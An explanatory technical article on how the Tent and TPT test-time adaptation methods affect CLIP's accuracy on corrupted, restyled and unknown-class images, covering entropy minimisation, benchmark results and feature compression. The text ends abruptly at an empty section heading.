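# How Tent, TPT and related test-time adaptation methods degrade on noisy and out-of-distribution inputs to CLIP

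## What do Tent and TPT do to CLIP, and what is a noisy input?

Test-time adaptation methods change a trained model, or the rule that turns its outputs into predictions, while the model is in use. They use only unlabeled test images. Their purpose is to reduce the harm from distribution shift, where test images differ from the training data. A classifier that does well on images like its training data loses accuracy when the sensor is noisy, the weather is bad, or the images are drawings instead of photographs, and there is usually nobody available to label new examples.

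CLIP, an image-text matching model that OpenAI released in 2021, also loses accuracy under such shifts. Much of the work on reducing this loss builds on two methods, Tent and test-time prompt tuning (TPT). Tent adjusts a small set of numbers in a model's normalisation layers to make it more confident over a batch of images. TPT adjusts the text that describes the classes to make CLIP more confident about a single image. Neither method can check whether the added confidence is justified, and each makes CLIP less accurate on some inputs.

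### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training pushed up the cosine similarity of vectors that belonged to a true pair and pushed it down for every mismatched pairing in the batch. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one, so it depends on the angle between them and not on their size.)

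No class list enters into any of this. To build a classifier, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a dog", encodes all the descriptions, and picks the class whose text vector makes the smallest angle with the image vector. For an image vector $f$ and text vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(f, t_j)/\tau)}$$

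The scaled similarities $z_k = \cos(f, t_k)/\tau$ are the logits, which the softmax turns into probabilities. CLIP learned the temperature $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, small differences in cosine similarity become large differences in probability. Three classes with cosine similarities of 0.2500, 0.2431 and 0.2321 get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a change of 0.007 in a single cosine is enough to erase the first class's lead. A small change in the features from either encoder can therefore change the answer.

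Radford and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. An adaptation method can therefore change either the image vector or the class vectors. Changing the class vectors looked promising from the start, because CLIP is sensitive to wording. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class photograph collection, by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5.

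Zero-shot CLIP is CLIP used in this way, with all its weights frozen and no labelled examples of the task. It is the baseline that any adaptation method has to beat.

### Entropy and the direction of its gradient

Tent and TPT share an objective. The entropy of a prediction,

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i,$$

is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Minimising entropy means changing parameters so that the probability concentrates.

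What that does to a prediction follows from a short derivation. The softmax has derivatives $\partial p_i/\partial z_k = p_i(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - p_k)$. Differentiating $H$ gives $-\sum_i (\log p_i + 1)\,\partial p_i/\partial z_k$, and the "+1" drops out because the probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero. What remains is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

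The prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from above has an entropy of about 0.90 nats, and the gradient of that entropy with respect to the logits is about (-0.23, 0.09, 0.14). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. A step of size one applied directly to the logits changes the prediction to roughly (0.68, 0.24, 0.08), which has an entropy of 0.81.

The formula doesn't include the true label, so the same step helps if the picture shows the first class and takes probability away from the right answer if it shows the second. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, point out that shuffling the class labels doesn't change the entropy, so entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is but not which class it favours. A class's logit rises when its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41 in the example.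 Two nearly tied leading classes can both exceed this threshold, but the top logit always gets the largest increase, a property that Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove and use in their account of how adaptation fails. The gradient is zero when the prediction is uniform or completely certain.

Tent and TPT change logits only indirectly. The chain rule passes the gradient on to the parameters each method tunes, and those parameters affect many images or many classes at once, so the logits that actually rise may not be the ones the formula favours. Sukumar and Thayasiyam claim only that there is a force on the logits, not that the logits move as a result.

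Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) gave empirical evidence in *Tent* that minimizing entropy, which requires no labels, could reduce errors. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, low-entropy predictions were wrong less often than high-entropy ones, and heavier corruption came with higher entropy. These correlations across images don't show that lowering entropy on a given set of images will make predictions on them more accurate. Wang and colleagues also tested this across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Entropy and supervised loss both fell in most combinations, but the changes in the two had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.22.

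### Tent, step by step

Tent is older than CLIP. Wang and colleagues posted the paper in 2020 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2021, and they designed the method for ordinary classifiers with a fixed set of outputs, mostly residual networks with batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer works on each channel of features separately. It subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

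$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Before the first test batch arrives, Tent throws away the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that the network stored during training and freezes every parameter except the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model. It then runs a batch of unlabelled images through the network, computing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from that batch at each layer, and outputs the predictions. Next comes the loss, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes as the mean entropy over the batch:

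$$L_{\text{Tent}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)$$

One gradient step on this loss updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The next batch starts from the new values, and the process repeats until there are no more images. Because the update comes after the predictions, a batch does not benefit from its own update unless it goes through a second forward pass. On ImageNet, the batch size was 64 and the learning rate was 0.00025, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. On the smaller datasets, the batch size was 128 and the learning rate was 0.001, using Adam.

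A model can trivially minimise entropy on a single image by putting all the probability on the class it already ranks highest. Wang and colleagues counted on sharing parameters across a batch to prevent this, since one set of scales and shifts has to serve every image. But *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024), which writes out the same loss for CLIP, notes that assigning every image to a single arbitrary label also trivially brings the batch loss to zero.

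In its original setting, Tent cut the error on the most severe level of corrupted CIFAR-10 from 40.8% to 14.3%, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 67.2% to 37.3%. Most of the improvement came from recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the test data, which alone brought the errors down to 17.3% and 42.6%. The entropy gradient accounts for the last 3 and 5 points. The paper also reports that Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, two re-collected test sets, and that it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

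Many of the CLIP experiments use a Vision Transformer as the image encoder, and transformers have layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance within the features of each image, so there are no stored batch statistics for Tent to replace. Replacing those statistics produced most of Tent's improvement on residual networks; with a transformer, only the entropy step is left. Studies also adapt different layers. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, update the normalisation layers of the image encoder, while Kang and Guo update those of both encoders, which also changes the class vectors. Two results for "Tent on CLIP" may therefore come from rather different interventions.

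### TPT, step by step

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced TPT, which was built specifically for CLIP. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes it as the first method to adapt a pre-trained vision-language model at test time. For each test image, TPT adjusts only the prompt and leaves both encoders unchanged.

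1. Start from the prompt "a photo of a". Its four tokens enter the text encoder as four vectors, and these vectors are the only thing that will change.
2. Make 63 random crops of the image and resize them. Together with the original they form a set of 64 views.
3. Classify every view with the current prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction. Keep the tenth with the lowest entropy, which comes to about six views.
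4. Average the probability distributions of the views in the kept set $S$, and take the entropy of that average as the loss.
5. Carry the gradient back through the frozen text encoder and take one step on the four vectors, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005.
6. Classify the original image with the tuned prompt. Then restore "a photo of a" and clear the optimiser before the next image.

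In symbols, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TPT}} = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

TPT averages CLIP's predictions over the kept views and then takes the entropy, whereas Tent takes the entropy of each image's prediction and then averages. Suppose CLIP assigns all its probability to "cat" on one view and all of it to "dog" on another. Each prediction has zero entropy, so Tent's loss, applied to these views, would be zero. The average prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so TPT's loss can still be reduced. It reaches zero only when CLIP assigns all its probability to the same class on every kept view, which is why Shu and colleagues describe the objective as one of consistency between views.

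Step 3 filters the crops because they are random, and a small one can miss the object. In the procedure that Sukumar and Thayasiyam describe, a crop covers from 8% to 100% of the picture. The filter uses low entropy as a convenient sign that a crop still contains the object, but a low-entropy crop may not contain it.

Shu and colleagues chose to tune the prompt partly because changing the encoders risks distorting what they learned in pre-training, and partly because of their test results. They compared test-time optimisation of the whole model, the text encoder, the image encoder and the prompt. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain, and tuning the image encoder gave the worst result. The comparison did not include Tent's small set of scales and shifts, so it doesn't test Tent directly, but it suggests that the image side of CLIP is riskier to change. TPT is also slower than the plain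 model, taking 0.25 seconds per iteration against 0.10.

Some later studies vary the original procedure. Shu and colleagues used random crops for the ImageNet test sets and AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of a picture, for the fine-grained datasets. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses AugMix for 63 of the 64 views throughout and reserves one lightly altered view for the final prediction of the methods that need one. Sukumar and Thayasiyam use the average over the kept views as the answer, whereas the original procedure goes back to the test image. These small differences could matter because many of the accuracy gains in this field are also small.

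### Carrying changes forward or starting afresh

The two methods differ most in what they carry over from one input to the next. In the notation of *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), $\phi_t$ is the set of adjustable parameters when image or batch $t$ arrives, and $s_t$ is any external memory, such as a store of earlier features. An adaptation step maps $(s_t, \phi_t)$ and the new input to $(s_{t+1}, \phi_{t+1})$. In Tent, $\phi$ consists of the scales and shifts, and each batch starts from the values produced by all the earlier batches. In TPT, $\phi$ is the prompt, which is reset to $\phi_0$ after each image. Neither method keeps an external memory.

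Sheng and colleagues define episodic adaptation as using the information in a single test sample to improve the prediction for that sample, and online adaptation as working through a sequence of batches and drawing on the earlier ones. Because online adaptation keeps its updates, a bad change to the normalisation layers carries over to all later batches, while a bad prompt update in episodic adaptation affects only one prediction. However, an online method can learn something about the stream that no single image contains.

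The meaning of "episodic" varies between papers. Kang and Guo call their main protocol episodic because they reset the model whenever the corruption type changes. But the model carries its changes forward through the thousands of images within each type, so under Sheng and colleagues' definition the protocol is online adaptation with occasional resets.

### Three meanings of "noisy" and "out-of-distribution"

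The literature applies these two labels to three situations that have little in common from the point of view of an entropy step.

Corruption is damage to image quality, such as sensor noise, blur, compression artefacts or simulated fog. A corrupted picture of a dog still shows a dog, and "dog" is still on the class list. Natural shift is a change of style or source, such as a woodcut or plastic sculpture of a dog, and the correct class is still on the list. An unknown-class image shows something that no listed class describes. CLIP's probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so if the classes are aeroplane, cat and truck, a picture of a house number still gets probabilities for only those three.

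Lowering the entropy on a corrupted or restyled image can help or hurt, depending on whether the leading class is correct. On an image of an unknown class, any added confidence goes to a wrong class, so the model should reject the image. Accuracy is a sufficient measure for corrupted and restyled images. To handle unknown classes, Cao and colleagues reject images whose largest class probability (the MCM score) is too low and report Acc_H, a combined measure of classification and rejection.

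In their ICLR 2025 paper, Cao and colleagues use "noisy" only for images whose class is not on the list the model has to recognise. A photograph of a dog with heavy sensor noise therefore counts as clean if dogs are on the list, while a sharp photograph of a brick wall counts as noisy if brick walls are not. The meaning of "out-of-distribution" also varies between papers. Shu and colleagues apply it to the drawings in ImageNet-R because they differ from ImageNet photographs, but Cao and colleagues list ImageNet-R among their in-distribution datasets because the model has to recognise its classes. Shu and colleagues also write of "noisy" augmentations, by which they mean uninformative crops of a good picture.

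Huang and colleagues divide their benchmark into natural shifts, fine-grained tasks, corruptions and label shifts. Label shifts change the order of the stream, so that images of the same class arrive close together, but not the images themselves. None of the four categories covers unknown classes.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small benchmarks with 10 and 100 classes. Their corrupted versions, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, apply 15 types of corruption to the whole test set, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same to the ImageNet validation set. Four other datasets test natural distribution shift using ImageNet's categories.

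| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR test images under 75 corruption settings | 10 and 100 | 10,000 per setting |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images under 75 corruption settings | 1,000 | 50,000 per setting |
| ImageNet-V2 | Natural images collected independently of the original | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies | 200 | 7,500 |
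| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Scores on these sets can't be compared directly. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which makes the choice easier. This is probably part of why Shu and colleagues found that frozen CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder scores 74.0% on ImageNet-R but only 66.7% on ImageNet itself. ImageNet-A was built to be hard, but for a different network. Scores on the corruption sets also depend on which severities a study includes. Wang and colleagues reported results on the CIFAR versions at the highest severity only, but averaged ImageNet-C results over all five.

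The same photographs can serve as a classification task or as unknown-class inputs. In 2014 Cimpoi and colleagues published a set of texture photographs under the title *Describing Textures in the Wild*. Shu and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues call it DTD and use it as a classification task, in which the method must pick the right texture name from a list. Cao and colleagues call it Texture and mix its images into a stream of other pictures, such as CIFAR-10, and the method should decline to classify the texture images. The SUN collection of scenes is also used in both ways. A method can therefore improve on DTD and get worse on Texture with the same photographs, because the class list is different.

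## When do Tent and TPT beat unadapted CLIP?

If every test image belongs to a listed class, TPT usually beats zero-shot CLIP by two to four percentage points on natural shifts and by about one point on specialised tasks such as telling car models apart. On heavily corrupted photographs, its average gain is close to zero. Tent gains about half a point or less on natural shifts and specialised tasks, but 1.4 points on corrupted photographs.

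These estimates come from two benchmarks whose creators reran the methods themselves. Sheng and colleagues complain that most papers in the field copy older methods' scores from previous papers, even when the model checkpoint, prompt or test procedure differs. A gain over a copied score may therefore be due mostly to these differences rather than to the new method.

### Two benchmarks with shared code

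Sheng and colleagues presented the TTA-VLM benchmark at NeurIPS in 2025. It covers eight episodic and seven online methods. Huang and colleagues followed in June 2026 with TTABC, which covers more than 20. Each benchmark runs all its methods from shared code on the same 15 datasets: ImageNet, its four natural-shift sets, and ten datasets that both groups loosely call fine-grained. These ten include pet breeds, car models and aircraft variants, but also satellite images, textures, scenes and single frames from videos of human actions.

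Of the two benchmarks, only TTABC reports results for Tent or for corrupted images. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C, at the highest of its five severity levels.

Both use "a photo of a" followed by the class name as the default class description, and both make TPT's extra views with AugMix. In TTABC, Tent works on batches of 64 images, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no resets. Sheng and colleagues kept the hyperparameters that each method's inventors recommend, while Huang and colleagues used common defaults where they could, including plain stochastic gradient descent for TPT, which originally used AdamW.

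### Natural shifts and specialised tasks

TTABC gives these accuracies, in per cent, for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder:

| Test images | Zero-shot CLIP | Tent | TPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts (average of 4 datasets) | 57.20 | 57.55 | 59.91 |
| Fine-grained tasks (average of 10 datasets) | 63.76 | 64.29 | 64.99 |
| ImageNet-C (average of 15 corruption types) | 25.51 | 26.94 | 25.55 |
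| ImageNet-R alone | 73.98 | not reported | 76.52 |
| DTD (textures) alone | 44.39 | not reported | 46.57 |

The first row excludes ImageNet itself. Huang and colleagues report a natural-shift average of 61.70% for TPT in the text of their paper because they include ImageNet there as a fifth dataset.

Tent's gain of 0.35 points on natural shifts is too small to rely on. Huang and colleagues ran every experiment with one random seed, reported only averages for Tent, and tested it with only one image encoder. The gain may not carry over to other encoders, because BATCLIP, which also tunes normalisation layers, lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 CLIP on natural shifts from 40.71% to 19.88%.

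TPT's gain is larger, and it appears on all four natural-shift datasets: 4.25 points on ImageNet-A, 2.54 on ImageNet-R, 2.20 on ImageNet-V2 and 1.86 on ImageNet-Sketch. But TPT also gains 2.13 points on the ordinary ImageNet photographs, where there is no shift to correct. Its average gain on the shifted datasets other than ImageNet-A is almost the same, at 2.20 points. TPT therefore seems to help with drawings and sketches mostly by improving classification in general, rather than by correcting for the shift. CLIP's average accuracy on the four shifted datasets is 9.52 points below its ImageNet accuracy, and with TPT the gap is still 8.94 points.

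The fine-grained average combines very different results. TPT gains about 3 points on human actions and on scenes and 2.18 on textures, but on pets, aircraft and satellite images its accuracy is within 0.03 points of CLIP's.

Sheng and colleagues got somewhat better results from TPT and tested it on more models. The table gives accuracy without and with TPT. SigLIP and TeCoA are variants of the CLIP design.

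| Model | Fine-grained tasks | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 55.84 → 57.80 | 40.70 → 43.83 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 59.85 → 60.44 | 47.84 → 50.55 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 63.71 → 64.85 | 57.20 → 60.80 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 73.89 → 74.12 | 67.34 → 68.23 |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | 36.23 → 35.96 | not reported |

On ViT-B/16, TPT's average gain under natural shift is 3.60 points, which matches the 3.6 that Shu and colleagues reported when they introduced the method. Its gain on ImageNet-A is 6.95 points, compared with the 6.9 they reported. These results replicate the original findings, although Huang and colleagues got gains of only 2.71 and 4.25 points, respectively, with nominally the same method.

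*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which proposes its own method, also reports that all eight episodic baselines with public code beat zero-shot CLIP on natural shifts. In TTABC, however, two methods based on TPT, C-TPT and HisTPT, perform worse than CLIP.

### Later methods and other models

The main conclusion that Sheng and colleagues draw is that later methods add little to TPT once everyone works under the same conditions. On the fine-grained tasks the numbers support them. With ResNet-50, TPT has the highest average of the seven episodic methods they ran on that model. With ViT-B/16 it comes second by 0.01 points, behind MTA, which computes a robust average of the views' features and tunes nothing. (Some online methods do better on these tasks by reusing earlier test images.)

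The claim holds less well on natural shifts. ZERO, which takes a vote among the confident views without changing the prompt, reaches 62.48% accuracy on ViT-B/16 and 53.45% on ViT-B/32, compared with 60.80% and 50.55% for TPT. Three quarters of ZERO's lead on ViT-B/16 comes from ImageNet-A, so the lead is weaker evidence if that dataset isn't typical of natural shifts. TPT and most of its successors also make CLIP's stated confidence less reliable, which accuracy doesn't measure.

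TPT's gains are smaller on other models. SigLIP has two encoders like CLIP, but its training treated each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question instead of making the pairs in a batch compete. TPT adds 0.23 points to SigLIP's accuracy on fine-grained tasks and 0.89 on natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, it adds 1.68 points to SigLIP, compared with 6.95 to CLIP. ZERO raises SigLIP from 45.05% to 61.81% on the same dataset, so the views still contain useful information. The prompt step may help SigLIP so little partly because Shu and colleagues developed TPT's settings on CLIP, but Sheng and colleagues don't test this.

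TeCoA is a CLIP model whose image encoder was further trained on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors. This training makes the model harder to attack but greatly lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. It averages 36.23% on the fine-grained tasks, against 55.84% for plain CLIP with the same architecture. TPT lowers TeCoA's average slightly further, to 35.96%. It improves accuracy on six of the ten datasets, but the average falls, mainly because TPT loses 2.96 points on satellite images and 2.11 on flowers. On plain CLIP, TPT gained 4.73 points on the same satellite images. The average loss of 0.27 points is small, but five of the six episodic methods that Sheng and colleagues report for TeCoA lose accuracy, and the sixth gains only 0.29 points.

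TPT also helps less when the model already has a trained prompt. CoOp learns a prompt from labelled ImageNet images before deployment, and TPT improves the resulting model by 0.92 points on the fine-grained tasks, about half its improvement on plain CLIP.

### How the protocol moves the numbers

TPT's gains are small enough for differences in test procedure to matter. The two benchmarks report almost the same ImageNet-A accuracy for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/16 (47.87% and 47.80%), but different accuracies for TPT (52.12% and 54.75%). A new method that scored 54% would therefore beat TPT only if it were compared with the first figure. C-TPT's average on natural shifts is below CLIP's in TTABC (55.62%) but above it in TTA-VLM (59.33%), while CLIP averages 57.20% in both.

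The choice of optimiser may explain part of this. On its first step, AdamW moves each number in the prompt by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. Plain gradient descent moves it in proportion to the gradient, so the two can take steps of very different sizes at the same learning rate. Neither group tests this explanation. The augmentation used to create views also affects accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that TPT scored 53.77% on ImageNet-A with simple crops and flips and 52.03% with AugMix, but they kept AugMix as their default to match earlier work.

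Better wording of the class descriptions can also help CLIP more than adaptation does. On ImageNet, CLIP gained 3.5 points from averaging 80 templates, while TPT adds 2.13 in TTABC. A comparison that gives better text only to the adapted model will therefore overstate the benefit of adaptation.

This happens to some extent in TTABC. There, TPS, a method that shifts the class vectors directly instead of changing the prompt, starts with class vectors that combine several templates with descriptions written by GPT-4. It beats TPT by 3.10 points on natural shifts. In TTA-VLM, where TPS uses the same single template as the other methods, its lead is 0.97 points. Sheng and colleagues also tried several templates on the texture dataset, which raised zero-shot CLIP by 0.94 points and ZERO by 3.1, while some online methods got worse.

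### A learning rate that nobody can tune

The learning rate is the hardest of these choices to standardise. Huang and colleagues ran TPT on ImageNet-A at six rates, with one gradient step per image. Accuracy rose from 48.09% at a rate of 0.0001 to 52.03% at the default of 0.005 and 52.71% at 0.01, then fell to 47.44% at 0.05, slightly below unadapted CLIP. The 5.3-point gap between the best and worst rates is larger than TPT's gain over CLIP on that dataset in the same benchmark. At the default rate, taking 20 steps instead of one raised accuracy to 56.11% but lengthened the run from 26 minutes to more than six and a half hours.

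Developers normally choose the learning rate using labelled validation images, which test-time adaptation lacks. Choosing the settings that give the lowest prediction entropy, the obvious substitute, fails badly. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum for Tent on CIFAR-100-C, using an ordinary image classifier, not CLIP. The unadapted model scored 53.55%. Tent scored 60.16% with the combination chosen using the test labels, but 5.32% with the one chosen for lowest entropy. Giving every image the same label also minimises entropy, so this rule can select the settings that ruined the model.

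Other rules did better for Tent. Choosing the setting whose predictions changed least when the images were slightly altered gave 59.56%, and choosing with 100 labelled test images gave 59.17%. But another method, AdaContrast, fell to 37.97% under the first rule, and Cygert and colleagues found no label-free rule reliable across methods and datasets.

Borrowing a learning rate from another dataset isn't safe either. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment on long streams in which the researchers tuned learning rates with labels on ImageNet-C and then used them elsewhere. Two methods improved, but CoTTA, an online method, did better with its default rate than with the tuned one.

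Resetting after each image limits the damage from badly chosen settings. Cygert and colleagues found that only MEMO, which is episodic like TPT, was robust to the choice of settings. On CIFAR-100-C it stayed between 59.32% and 61.28% whichever rule was used to choose its settings. Huang and colleagues also describe CLIP methods as less fragile than older ones in this respect. A reset stops errors from accumulating, which is probably why TPT at its worst setting ended up half a point below CLIP and not near zero. It can't fix a bad learning rate, though, because the same rate is used for the next image.

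### Corrupted images

TPT's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is only 0.04 points above CLIP's because its losses on noise nearly cancel its gains on the other corruption types. Accuracy falls from 13.25% to 8.86% on Gaussian noise, from 14.16% to 9.63% on shot noise and from 13.49% to 9.67% on impulse noise, an average relative drop of nearly a third. TPT improves accuracy on each of the other 12 types by about 1.1 points on average, ranging from 0.27 on defocus blur to 2.31 on reduced contrast and on pixelation.

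A different mix of corruptions would therefore change TPT's average result. If only the blur, weather and digital types were included, TPT would appear to help a little on every corruption. For images from a noisy sensor, the evidence suggests leaving CLIP unadapted. The average change is also near zero with ResNet-50, where TPT takes CLIP from 11.26% to 11.66%.

Huang and colleagues also ran CoOp on ImageNet-C. Its prompt, trained on labelled examples, scored 28.66% against 25.51% for the hand-written one, with gains on all three noise types. It seems that a better prompt for corrupted images exists, but that TPT's entropy step on a single image doesn't produce it.

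Tent does better than TPT here, with a gain of 1.43 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of normalisation-layer methods to the fact that noise, blur and compression change low-level image statistics, while normalisation layers control how the network rescales its features. This can only partly explain the result for ViT-B/16, where Tent has no stored statistics to replace. Two later methods that tune the same layers with more selective objectives gain much more, about 6 and 9 points. Huang and colleagues don't break Tent's result down by corruption type, so Tent could still lose as much as TPT does on noise despite its average gain. In other studies, Tent has collapsed altogether on corrupted images.

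## Why does entropy minimisation collapse on corrupted images?

Corruption makes CLIP's image features more alike, which leads the model to assign too many images to a few classes. Entropy minimisation then makes the model more confident in those classes, whether or not they are right. On the worst corruptions, Tent ends up giving most images the same label, a failure researchers call prediction collapse. Experiments support each step of this account but don't yet explain why some CLIP-like models collapse on every corruption and others on none.

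### Corrupted images get similar features

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how far apart CLIP's image vectors lie under corruption. They scaled every vector $z_i$ to length one and used the true labels to compute two variances. The inter-class variance is the average squared distance between the mean vector of each class and the mean of all images:

$$V_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert \bar z_c - \bar z \rVert^2$$

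The intra-class variance is the average squared distance between the images of a class and the class mean. For good classification, it should be small and the inter-class variance should be large.

Intra-class and inter-class variance both fell steadily as severity increased, for all 15 corruption types. Corrupted images therefore become harder to tell apart, whether or not they belong to the same class. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse, and later papers call it feature compression. Bao's team also compared the variances with CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C across 76 settings (75 corrupted and one clean). Accuracy correlated more strongly with inter-class variance (0.98) than with intra-class variance (0.86). Severity affects both variance and accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that compression causes the errors.

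Bao and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified two-class model. An image's features have four parts: a class signal $\mu$, unrelated content such as the background, a shift $\delta$ that is the same for every image with that corruption, and random noise. The shift and the noise grow with the severity $s$. If the unrelated content takes up $d_{\text{irr}}$ dimensions and the noise $d_{\text{noise}}$, then scaling each vector to length one gives

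$$V_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{D}, \qquad V_{\text{intra}} = \frac{d_{\text{irr}} + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}{D}, \qquad D = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + d_{\text{noise}}\right)$$

Suppose $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 1$, $d_{\text{irr}} = 4$, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 4$ and $d_{\text{noise}} = 1$. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the inter-class variance falls from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.04, and the intra-class variance from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.32. Because the vectors have a fixed length, a larger shared shift leaves a smaller share of that length for the class signal.

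Without the shared shift, the intra-class variance in this example would rise to 0.89 at $s = 2$. The measured variance falls instead, so corruption seems to shift the features of different images in a similar way, even for sensor noise, where the pixel pattern differs from image to image.

Kang and Guo measure compression as the mean cosine similarity between pairs of images. For vectors of length one, the total variance is roughly one minus this number, so the two papers measure almost the same quantity. On CIFAR-10, the mean cosine for CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder is 0.79 on clean images. It rises to 0.82–0.85 for weather and most kinds of blur, 0.86–0.87 for most digital corruptions, and 0.90–0.92 for noise. Corruptions with higher cosines tend to reduce zero-shot CLIP's accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 types.

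### A proof for extreme compression

Kang and Guo try to prove that compression favours one class. Suppose that every image vector in a batch lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of a single direction. Let $k^*$ be the class whose text vector is closest to that direction, and let $\rho$ be its lead in cosine similarity over the runner-up. Their first proposition is that if $\rho > 2\varepsilon$, the average probability of $k^*$ over the batch satisfies

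$$\bar p_{k^*} \ge 1 - (K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{\rho - 2\varepsilon}{\tau}\right)$$

The proof uses the fact that moving an image vector by $\varepsilon$ changes its cosine with any text vector by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the cosine for $k^*$ falls by $\varepsilon$ and a rival's rises by $\varepsilon$, so $k^*$ still leads by at least $\rho - 2\varepsilon$ on every image. Dividing by the temperature $\tau$ converts this lead to logits, so each of the $K-1$ rivals has at most $\exp(-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau)$ times the probability of $k^*$. If $x$ is the rivals' combined probability divided by that of $k^*$, then the probability of $k^*$ is $1/(1+x)$, which is at least $1-x$.

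The guarantee weakens quickly as the images spread out. With ten classes, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.06$, setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ leaves a lead of 0.04, or 4 in logits, and the bound is $1 - 9e^{-4}$, about 0.84. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the remaining logit lead is 2 and the bound is $1 - 9e^{-2}$, which is negative and therefore uninformative, although the intermediate form $1/(1+x)$ still gives 0.45.

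Real features are much more spread out than this. If the mean pairwise cosine of a large set of images is $c$, their average vector has length $\sqrt c$, so no direction can have an average cosine above $\sqrt c$ with them. The root-mean-square distance of the images from any direction is then at least $\sqrt{2 - 2\sqrt c}$, and $\varepsilon$ must be at least this large because it has to cover the farthest image. On the four corruptions where Tent collapses on CLIP ViT-B/16, the mean cosine is 0.907 before adaptation, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.31 and $\rho$ would have to exceed 0.62.

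Kang and Guo don't report $\rho$, but a value that high is implausible because it would mean a lead of 62 in logits. Zero-shot accuracy also rules it out. If the condition held, CLIP would rank the same class first on every image in a batch and score about 10% on a balanced ten-class test, but it scores 43.7% on these four corruptions.

With a lead of 0.06, the proposition applies only if the mean cosine is above 0.999. The highest average in Kang and Guo's tables is 0.978, for a ResNet-101 model that has already collapsed under Tent. The proposition therefore describes a limiting case. Kang and Guo write that entropy minimisation is harmful only where compression is strong enough for the bound to take effect, but their measurements don't support this.

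Compression can still bias CLIP's predictions in practice. The proof allows for the worst case, in which an image vector moves directly towards a rival's text vector and away from that of $k^*$. Most differences between real images probably have little to do with either text vector. Kang and Guo found that, before any adaptation, CLIP's predictions became more concentrated on one class as they increased the severity of Gaussian noise.

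### How a favoured class takes over

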